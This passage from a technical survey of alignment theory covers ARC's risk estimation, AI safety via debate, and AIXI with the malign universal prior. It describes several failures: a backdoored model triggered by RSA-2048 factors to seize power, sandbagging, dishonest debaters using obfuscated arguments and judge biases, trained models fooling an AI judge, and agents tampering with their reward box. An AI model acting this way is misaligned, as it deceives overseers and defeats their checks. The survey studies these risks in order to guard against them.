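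His other objection uses an old example of Christiano's. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has yet factored, and then tries to seize power. Almost any distribution of inputs that developers can write down gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure would then be tiny, and training would have almost nothing to reduce. Watching the training might reveal the trigger, but it would not by itself make the estimate larger. ARC acknowledges the problem and says that the input distributions must include some that nobody can feasibly sample. For example, the phrase "the prime factors of RSA-2048" describes an input precisely without anyone having to compute it. Matolcsi knew of no worked-out solution.

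### Good mathematics and an uncertain safety case

The work on random networks answers one of Matolcsi's doubts, whether low probability estimation works at all. When he wrote, the main evidence was the disappointing tests on language models. There is now a proof for one class of networks and a clear advantage over sampling on rare events. But ARC wants to measure danger in trained networks, whose weights are not independent and random, and the later steps of its plan are much less developed.

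Relying on real data is one weak point. Winer thinks developers can learn about the inputs by sampling them, because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to fool anyone. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data, but that exception may have to be much wider, since AI systems now write a good deal of the text that other AI systems read. A random sample represents common messages whoever wrote them, but an AI could also write messages that trigger a failure and are too rare to appear in the sample.

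Someone also has to define a catastrophe. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that whether an action serves people depends on what they meant and on its effects in the world, so it can't be determined by analyzing the weights. Christiano replied that the current work is limited to questions with precise definitions, such as how often a model wins at chess. He thinks a good estimator would detect a model that had decided to play badly, because the model's predicted chance of winning would fall. For takeover attempts, the estimator could predict the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. But a model might take over in a way that no investigation would detect, and Christiano says the account of this part is far from complete.

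ARC hopes to cover such cases with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason, such as a hacked camera. Winer admits that he can't say how this would work and that it is mostly on hold. He also says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

### A repair or a retreat?

Requiring access to the training run was a legitimate repair. ARC set out to help developers build safe systems, and developers can watch their own training runs. The change would also cover any structure that forms during training and is hard to recover later, not just one strange program. It doesn't look like a last-minute fix either, because according to Matolcsi, ARC already planned to build explanations alongside training while he worked there, before it published the matching sampling principle.

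The repair restricts the claim, because a method that needs the training record can't certify a network of unknown origin. That is an important loss for anyone who wanted such certification. The repair is also only a conjecture so far. ARC has no result for an obfuscated network comparable to Arnon and Yogev's security proof for their repair of Fiat-Shamir, and Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

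ARC's larger departure from its original goal is its reliance on a catastrophe detector, which has little to do with obfuscation. Eliciting latent knowledge was supposed to reveal that the diamond was gone even when every camera showed it in place. If the footage fools the detector, even a perfect estimate of how often the detector will raise the alarm misses the theft. ARC has postponed that problem to work on one it can state precisely. That order is reasonable, but ARC would be retreating from its original goal if it treated estimating the detector's output as the whole task.

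## Debate between optimal players: when a perfect overseer is assumed

Doctored camera footage might not fool an overseer if a second AI gains by exposing the trick. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems this way. Two copies of a model, here called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

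"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, prices and the weather, but the debate follows only the line of argument that the players think will decide it. If both are strong players, that line is evidence about the arguments they left out, much as a single game of Go helps an amateur tell which of two professionals is better.

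### What optimal play can decide

To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, and let the debaters compute without limit. Alice can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = 1.$$

This means that Alice has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good answer, and so on until $H$ sides with her. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. A judge who checks a single AI's answer without a debate can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them.

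Counting prime numbers shows how such a debate works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26.

1. Alice has to say how many are in each half, and claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The second number should be 10.
2. Bob points to the second half.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again points to the part with the wrong count.
4. After at most seven splits, a single number is left, such as 91. Alice has to say that it is prime, the judge finds that it is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

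For all the numbers up to $2^{300}$, far too many for anyone to list, 300 splits are enough.

The argument idealizes both the players and the judge. Optimal players can count the primes in any range, so Bob can always locate the lie. The judge always evaluates the one small remaining step correctly. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took it to show that, in theory, a weak judge need not limit what debate can teach a strong AI.

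### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for debate rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts. People debated physics problems, and for the later debates the researchers chose judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters used tricks such as evading questions or changing what an ambiguous word meant, so the researchers made the rules stricter. One new rule, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. In debates between humans, a teammate who had read only the earlier part stood in for the copy. If the players have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

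One strategy survived all these repairs. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call it an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the false step. They give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether $A$ is true. Alice can split each of them again with a new statement, and exactly one of the four resulting claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

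Bob has only an even chance of choosing the right half at each split. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks one at random, the judge catches the flaw 0.1% of the time. The judge would need about 700 debates to have an even chance of catching it once, and training would reward the lie in nearly all of them.

Bob can sometimes explain to the judge why an argument is suspicious. Suppose Alice argues that the unfactored number RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob can point out that factors are hard to find, so the failure to find a mistake in her argument is little reason to believe it. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, apparently without any such sign. An expert may distrust an argument because of intuition gained from many similar problems, which is hard to justify step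 by step to a layperson.

Rejecting every long argument wouldn't help either, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can insist that an honest argument has a mistake somewhere, and the judge has no good way to tell whether it does.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. The guarantee then shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, the class of problems whose answers have a polynomial-length proof that a fast randomized algorithm can check. The 2018 theorem is still true, but it no longer supports the hope that debate could verify arguments too large for anyone to write down.

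### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a result for honest debaters with limited computing power. In its simplest form, the debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob reads it and names one step as wrong.
3. A person judges that step.

If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest player needs to do work proportional to $T \log T$, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. Obfuscation fails because Bob has the complete argument and enough time to check all of it.

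The proof assumes that the complete argument exists and is short enough to write down. An AI that designs a program would have to document why every part of it works. If the AI knows something only from patterns in its training data, such an argument may not exist. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge any step.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgement as probabilistic. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study on the grounds that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

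Small inaccuracies can add up over a long argument, so this version also assumes that changing each judgement's probability by at most $\delta$ changes the conclusion's probability by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements required grows with $K^2$. For an argument of a million steps with $K = 1{,}000$, that is a million judgements before constant factors, so debate needs no fewer judgements than checking every step. The constant factors are also large. With those printed in the protocol, even $K = 1$ requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though this figure is a by-product of the proof and not a forecast.

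Other theorists have approached the cost of oversight differently. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to look at only a tiny part of a debate, an amount that grows with the logarithm of the question's size, but it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps the limits on computing power and studies protocols in which a single AI has to prove its answer without an opponent.

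### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to arguments too long to write out. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice answers the question and splits the argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true, and can also say how the subclaims depend on each other.
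3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average, she therefore gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, even though Bob never found the flaw.

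A dishonest Bob can make the same move against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still give each a 90% chance of being true and insist that one must be false. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on any subclaim, so Alice gains little by being right.

The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If the conclusion depends on all $q$ subclaims being true, then $\rho = q$. Suppose instead that Alice argues that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, Bob has to give at least some supporting studies a 25% chance of being wrong, however many studies there are. Here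 $\rho = 4$, so a dishonest Bob has to make a much larger error than he would if the conclusion depended on every one of many subclaims.

The main theorem has two halves:

- **An honest Alice can win.** If Alice can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, Alice's expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting.
- **A dishonest Alice can't profit from obfuscation.** For every Alice there is a Bob, with somewhat more computing power, who keeps Alice's average reward below about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the fraction of questions that Alice answers correctly.

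The second half doesn't need stability. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is true, so instability makes debate less useful but not unsafe. But stability matters a great deal for training. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, the older method would find a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. Ignoring constant factors, about eight debates would give a useful signal with $\rho = 2$.

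Mathematical proofs usually fail the stability condition, because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Another problem is the amount of computation Bob needs. The bound on this amount includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about 4,000 with four subclaims per level and about a billion with ten. $\rho$ can be far below $q$ only if $q$ is fairly large, so the arguments that would gain most from the protocol also require a lot of computation.

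The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers to the subclaims, so nobody could run it. The result holds on average over questions, not for every question. According to the July 2026 version, the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error.

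### What the safety case still needs

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues comes mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It sets out how someone might one day argue that an AI research assistant trained by debate is safe. Besides a low-stakes setting, it depends on three main assumptions that remain to be tested:

- **The debaters explore.** A model that never tries a strong counterargument can't be rewarded for it, so it could deliberately avoid arguments that it doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no established method.
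- **Obfuscated arguments don't win.** Prover-estimator debate is meant to ensure this, but it requires stability. In the diagram of the safety case, the box for evidence of stability is empty.
- **Human input is good enough.** In training, a model that imitates human judges would decide most debates. The safety case therefore needs evidence that people's systematic errors are small and that the model imitates people accurately.

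The sketch compares debate with a hypothetical process that generates every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every branch. This process would be far too large to run, and the sketch doesn't assume that any single judge is perfect. The developers would need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process is nearly always right. A counterexample based on obfuscated arguments would challenge the first claim, while one based on systematic human errors would challenge the second.

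Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life, not just to justify deployment. This criticism is fair but applies less to a sketch written to find missing research before anyone builds the system.

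### When the judge has a blind spot

Suppose that the judge in the prime-counting debate is right about every number up to 100 except 91, which the judge believes is prime. If Alice says there are 26 primes, she can arrange the counts so that the dispute ends at 91, and she wins. If she honestly says there are 25, Bob can challenge the ranges that contain 91 until it is the only number left, and the judge sides with him. This single mistake would make training teach the wrong answer every time. Stronger players make the judge's error more harmful, because players who chose ranges at random would rarely reach 91.

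This is another case of adversarial selection. Random errors don't have the same effect, because neither player can predict them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allow for judgements that vary, but leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about a particular set of questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

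There was a hint of this in the first debate experiment, in which Irving and colleagues let two debaters reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread over many digits, but the lies that still succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only non-zero pixels, so an honest player couldn't show the blank space that would rule out an 8.

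Systematic errors also affect human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the study kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But a trained debater would also select for such manipulations.

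Debate can still help people. Carro and colleagues had people choose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, with about half of them starting from a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas hearing from a single AI advocate didn't help. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

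Juries are an obvious remedy if their members make different mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly. A possible reason is that AI judges share most of their mistakes, as the best ones did in the tests in *SLMJury* (2026). The best jury of three in those tests was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

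Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. In the three pairs that met both conditions, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them.

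The best evidence on training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

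This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's statements, in most cases to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Like the white lines in the robot-hand experiment, the word limit dealt with the bias the researchers had noticed, but it also prevents the critic from giving long explanations that might be useful.

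None of these experiments tests the obfuscated-arguments counterexample well, because their debates were much too short for a thousand-step argument with one hidden flaw. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

### Harmless and fatal idealizations

The assumption that judges make no random errors was harmless, because theorists could let judgements vary and still prove a useful result. The resources required depend on how sensitive the argument is to that variation.

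The fatal assumption was that an honest player can always find a lie. Making the players stronger doesn't help enough if the flaw gets exponentially harder to find as the argument gets longer, because a dishonest player can choose the length. Once the debaters' computing power is limited, the original argument fails for most of the problems that made it attractive. The assumption was easy to miss because it looked like an ordinary exaggeration of the debaters' ability. Such exaggerations are often harmless, and a reader might expect a proof about unlimited players to hold approximately for very strong ones, just as a linear approximation does for small steps.

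The counterexample refuted the argument for debate but did not show that debate itself cannot work. Later protocols repair the argument, since each comes with a proof that honest players can win without unlimited computation. However, these proofs cover only arguments that someone can write out in full or arguments that are stable. It is still unknown how many important questions have such arguments.

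The assumption that the judge has no systematic errors is harder to classify. Obfuscated arguments would have defeated the original reasoning even with a perfect judge, so this assumption did not cause its failure. But the repaired protocols still rely on it, and the experiments show that debaters can exploit real judges. Irving and colleagues hoped that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' own abilities would limit debate. Nobody has shown where that threshold is or whether people are above it. Developers might be able to manage a short list of known biases by restricting the players or avoiding questions that people judge badly. An unknown bias is more dangerous, because a capable debater might find it before the developers do.

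## Unlimited computation: AIXI and the universal prior

In the theory of debate, the assumption of unlimited computing power hid the main difficulty. Some researchers make the same assumption on purpose, to find out what they don't yet understand. Nate Soares defends the practice in *MIRI's Approach*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, with the simple goal of making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody could say what program to run on it, and more computing power wouldn't help, so Soares concludes that some idea must be missing.

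In *Unbounded analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues that if you can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, you certainly can't solve it with less. His example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a chess move, unlike a step in arithmetic, doesn't follow necessarily from the one before. Claude Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a machine would have to do, and in 1950 he described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. No real computer could finish that search, and it took 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

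This is convincing for programs that people design, but less so for programs that a search process finds. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, acknowledge that evolution produced human brains by brute force, without any theory of how they work. Soares could accept this, since he claimed that building a powerful system without understanding it is dangerous, not that it is impossible.

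Critics reply that unlimited computation also creates problems no real system has. The diamond-maker has to find the carbon atoms inside its model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles. That seems hard if the machine replaces one complete model with another. A real system switches between several rough models, so its designers instead have to work out how to keep those models consistent. Soares answered, correctly, that anyone with too much computing power can leave some of it unused, but the critics were worried that assuming unlimited computation would lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place.

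Yudkowsky warns against a related mistake, assuming away the confusing part of a problem. Suppose we want to know how an AI could trust a successor it has designed. The answer is easy if we let the AI simulate the successor exactly, but the original puzzle was how to trust a mind you can't fully predict.

### Weighting every program

Anyone who predicts from data needs starting probabilities. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a set that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Feed a universal computer $U$ a series of coin flips and let it run them as a program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior of a sequence $x$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

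$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers the programs $p$ whose output starts that way. To predict the next symbol, one discards the programs that got the data wrong and adds up the weights of those that remain.

If some 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the resulting predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the data go on. (Giving the right answer a probability of one half adds one bit of loss.) But no computer can calculate the prior exactly, because there is no general way to determine what a program will eventually output. A computer can get closer by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close it is.

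Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, turns this predictor into an agent. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $o$ and $r$ are the observations and rewards the agent receives, $m$ is the last step it plans for, and each program $q$ is a possible environment that takes the agent's actions as input. AIXI averages the total reward over all environments that fit its experience, and assumes it will choose equally well at every later step.

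Suppose only two environments still fit AIXI's observations. In the first, a 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, a 13-bit program, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 5. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the expected reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 5/9 for the right, and AIXI pulls the left. If the right lever gave 10 in the longer program, AIXI would pull it instead.

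According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average under the universal prior, though some may do better in a particular environment. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is close to true by definition.

### Manipulators inside a short program

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior might be "malign", meaning that its predictions could serve the interests of agents simulated inside the programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, gives a compact version. The failure story runs as follows:

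1. Someone uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and bases important decisions on the predictions.
2. An honest program for the camera data has to contain the laws of physics and instructions for finding this one camera in the universe, so it is fairly long.
3. Some very short programs simulate simple universes for so long that intelligent life develops there. The prior depends only on a program's length, so the enormous running time costs nothing.
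4. Some of the inhabitants discover how simple their universe is. They realize that it has a large weight in the universal prior, and that they could influence anyone who relies on the prior.
5. They pick places in their universe that a simple output rule might read, and write there the data that such a camera would record.
6. Their data are correct for years. Then, at an important moment, they write a false prediction that makes the user do what they want.

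Whether this works depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and the manipulated one 990. Both have reproduced all the data so far, so only their weights count:

$$\frac{2^{-990}}{2^{-1000}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

The false prediction then gets a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. Collecting more data beforehand would not help, because the two programs make the same predictions until the false one. If the manipulated program were instead 10 bits longer, the false prediction would get a probability of only 0.1%.

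The inhabitants' own choices also affect the odds. If they make the attempt with 1% probability, the odds in their favour fall by about 7 bits, from 1,024:1 to about 10:1. If they must also choose this camera from 1,000 equally tempting targets, the odds become about 98:1 against them.

Christiano expected the manipulators to have an advantage because they would target only places where someone uses the prior for important decisions, while an honest program has to pick out a camera from everything in its universe. Michael Cohen, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, objects that another program could select from those important places directly. That program should be shorter because it would not need to simulate a civilization that makes the same selection, and it would contain no one with a reason to lie. Christiano doubted that a program could describe "an important prediction"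 so briefly. A program that simulates a simple universe can get the same result without such a description, because the universe's inhabitants work out for themselves which predictions are important.

Cohen also argued that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe the program outputs. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives $3^{80}$, or about $10^{38}$, possible output rules, and nothing inside the universe indicates which is correct. Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know. They could write the same message in many places, such as the most energetic events they can produce, and a simple rule seems more likely to read from one of those places than from an ordinary camera on Earth.

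Nobody has calculated the program lengths, and a few dozen bits either way would reverse the conclusion. Christiano later adopted the standard that a failure story is plausible until someone proves it implausible. By that standard, the argument is enough to reject any claim that the universal prior is safe to rely on, but not to show that the prior is malign.

### Does the argument survive a time limit?

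The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The manipulators could influence a predictor that uses the universal prior, but they live inside a program, and no program can compute that prior, so they can't simulate the predictor or a world that contains it. They could simulate worlds where people use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence the substitute, because people who want answers in a reasonable time will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow.

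A speed penalty can easily outweigh a difference in length. Suppose we subtract one bit for every doubling of the running time, and the manipulated program takes a trillion times as long as an honest one. The manipulated program loses about 40 bits, so its 10-bit advantage becomes a 30-bit disadvantage, and the odds go from 1,024 to 1 in its favour to about a billion to 1 against. The honest program in Christiano's story is slow too, if it simulates our universe from the beginning. With a strict limit on running time, both programs would lose to cruder models that describe only the camera's surroundings.

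One reply was that the manipulators don't have to simulate their target, just as an expert on a panel of ten can guess how to win over a government without building a copy of it. Another was that theorists often study an idealized case and then correct for the main differences, as when they estimate a program's running time from its worst case.

nostalgebraist answered with a distinction from applied mathematics. In a *regular* problem, a small departure from the ideal makes a small difference to the answer. In a *singular* problem, even a tiny departure changes the answer completely. Leaving out friction, for instance, works well for a heavy ball falling a short way. It fails for an aeroplane wing, because friction creates a thin layer of slow air around the wing that greatly affects the forces on it. The linear approximation in gradient descent is of the regular kind, since its error disappears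 as the steps get shorter. nostalgebraist thought the manipulation argument was singular, because an approximate predictor would contain agents who use a rougher approximation, which would contain agents who use a still rougher one, and nobody has shown where this leads.

A defender suggested avoiding the regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. A critic objected that the manipulators might get only noise from it. The defender replied that if the oracle narrowed $2^{100}$ possible messages to two, it would still have conveyed 99 bits. Neither had a formal model of the situation, so the question remains open.

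The story about simulated universes therefore probably doesn't apply to predictors that anyone could run. According to Cohen, Christiano thought only that it might be correct for the AI systems people will actually build. But even without infinite computing power or aliens, any search through a rich enough set of programs may find one that contains an agent with its own goals, and that predicts well until a mistake would benefit the agent. Such an agent would need to be more efficient than the other programs in the search, which is possible because practical learning methods are rarely as efficient as they could be.

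### The anvil

The other counterexample concerns AIXI's own body. In the formula, every environment $q$ receives the agent's actions from outside, and the agent keeps choosing them until step $m$. AIXI can consider an environment where rewards stop after it drops an anvil on a certain computer, but not the possibility that this computer chooses its actions and that destroying it would end those choices. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and doesn't expect the game to alter the player's mind.

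Yudkowsky points out in *Unbounded analysis* that a simple program exists for an agent protected by such a barrier. Once the agent can damage itself, nobody has a program that works, even with unlimited computing power. A designer could add a term for "the value of everything that happens to the agent's own hardware" to the formula, but without a way to calculate that term, the designer has named the problem without solving it.

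The anvil problem is part of a wider gap between agents like AIXI, which act on their world from outside, and agents that are part of it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world that she is trying to change, which makes her an *embedded* agent. Her situation differs from Alexei's in four connected ways:

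- She has no fixed channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it.
- She can think about herself and change how she thinks.
- She is made of the same material as everything else.

An agent that knows its own program can go wrong even in a trivial decision. Suppose it can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and Löb's theorem says that whenever we can prove this about a statement, we can also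 prove the statement itself. If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Extra computing power causes the mistake here, because an agent that stopped searching early would have taken the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant object that making AIXI far larger than its world removes what they want to understand. They don't object to AIXI being impossible to run, since a theorist can learn a great deal from such a model. They also think that developers with the wrong basic concepts will be in a bad position when they try to make powerful systems safe, though they don't predict that real AI systems will choose the smaller banknote.

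### Must a world-model have inputs?

Cohen thinks that part of this programme asks for something impossible. He argues that a model of the world must have inputs and outputs, even though the world itself has none. To compare two actions, an agent needs a function that takes an action and returns a prediction, or one that produces both together. Many successful models have an input that corresponds to nothing in physics, though people may dislike this. Cohen counts the lack of a known complete formal alternative as some evidence that none exists.

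This is a good reply to anyone who wants a model with no inputs, but it doesn't answer the anvil problem. A model can have an input for the agent's actions and also represent how that input might stop working. For example, a chess program needs an input for moves, but its model doesn't have to exclude the possibility that someone unplugs it.

Recent formal work has tried to keep Hutter's mathematics and remove the barrier. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change, an agent called joint AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Researchers usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. But they also prove that a small correction, rescaling the predictions so their probabilities add up to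 one, lets it learn every deterministic environment. The proof of failure also relies on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own and might never produce a bad sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice.

Other agents create a similar difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable in a way that its hypotheses do not cover. Reflective oracles solve this part of the problem. If the agent and its hypotheses can use the same oracle, the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program that runs forever can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing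 power, so it is unclear how it would evaluate a chance to improve its own thinking.

### What changes when computation is limited

Hutter also defined a version of AIXI that needs only finite computing power, which Yudkowsky (2015) describes. It considers only programs shorter than a length $l$ that finish within a time $t$. If $t$ is too short for a program to simulate a universe until life appears, Christiano's manipulators cannot arise. The anvil problem remains because every program still receives the agent's actions from outside. No program has time to simulate the agent, which must run a huge number of programs for up to time $t$ each.

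The same blind spot could affect a machine far weaker than AIXI. A cleaning robot might plan ten steps ahead and compare a few dozen hypotheses about the room, none of which includes its own processor. It would then have no reason to avoid spilling water on itself. The designer could add a rule that a wet processor means no more reward, but that rule would cover only water, much as Dantzig's repairs to his diet covered only the food that had just caused trouble.

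In Musgrave's terms, unlimited computation is a heuristic assumption, and the manipulation argument shows that conclusions about the universal prior may not hold once someone drops it. The barrier between agent and world is a domain assumption. It is harmless for a program that plays chess on a computer it can't affect, but false for a robot or for an AI agent with access to the servers it runs on. Trained models may not share AIXI's inability to represent damage to its own hardware, since they learn from human writing that computers break. But a proof about AIXI can't show how such a model would treat its own hardware.

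Soares describes a similar limit on what AIXI can show about rewards. The brute-force method solves any task whose score comes out of an indestructible box. If the agent can open the box, the plan with the highest predicted score very likely alters the box to give the highest score every time. A developer who relies on an AIXI-style argument therefore has to explain what stops the agent from opening the box, whatever the agent's computing power.

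## The off-switch game: a rational human and a correct prior

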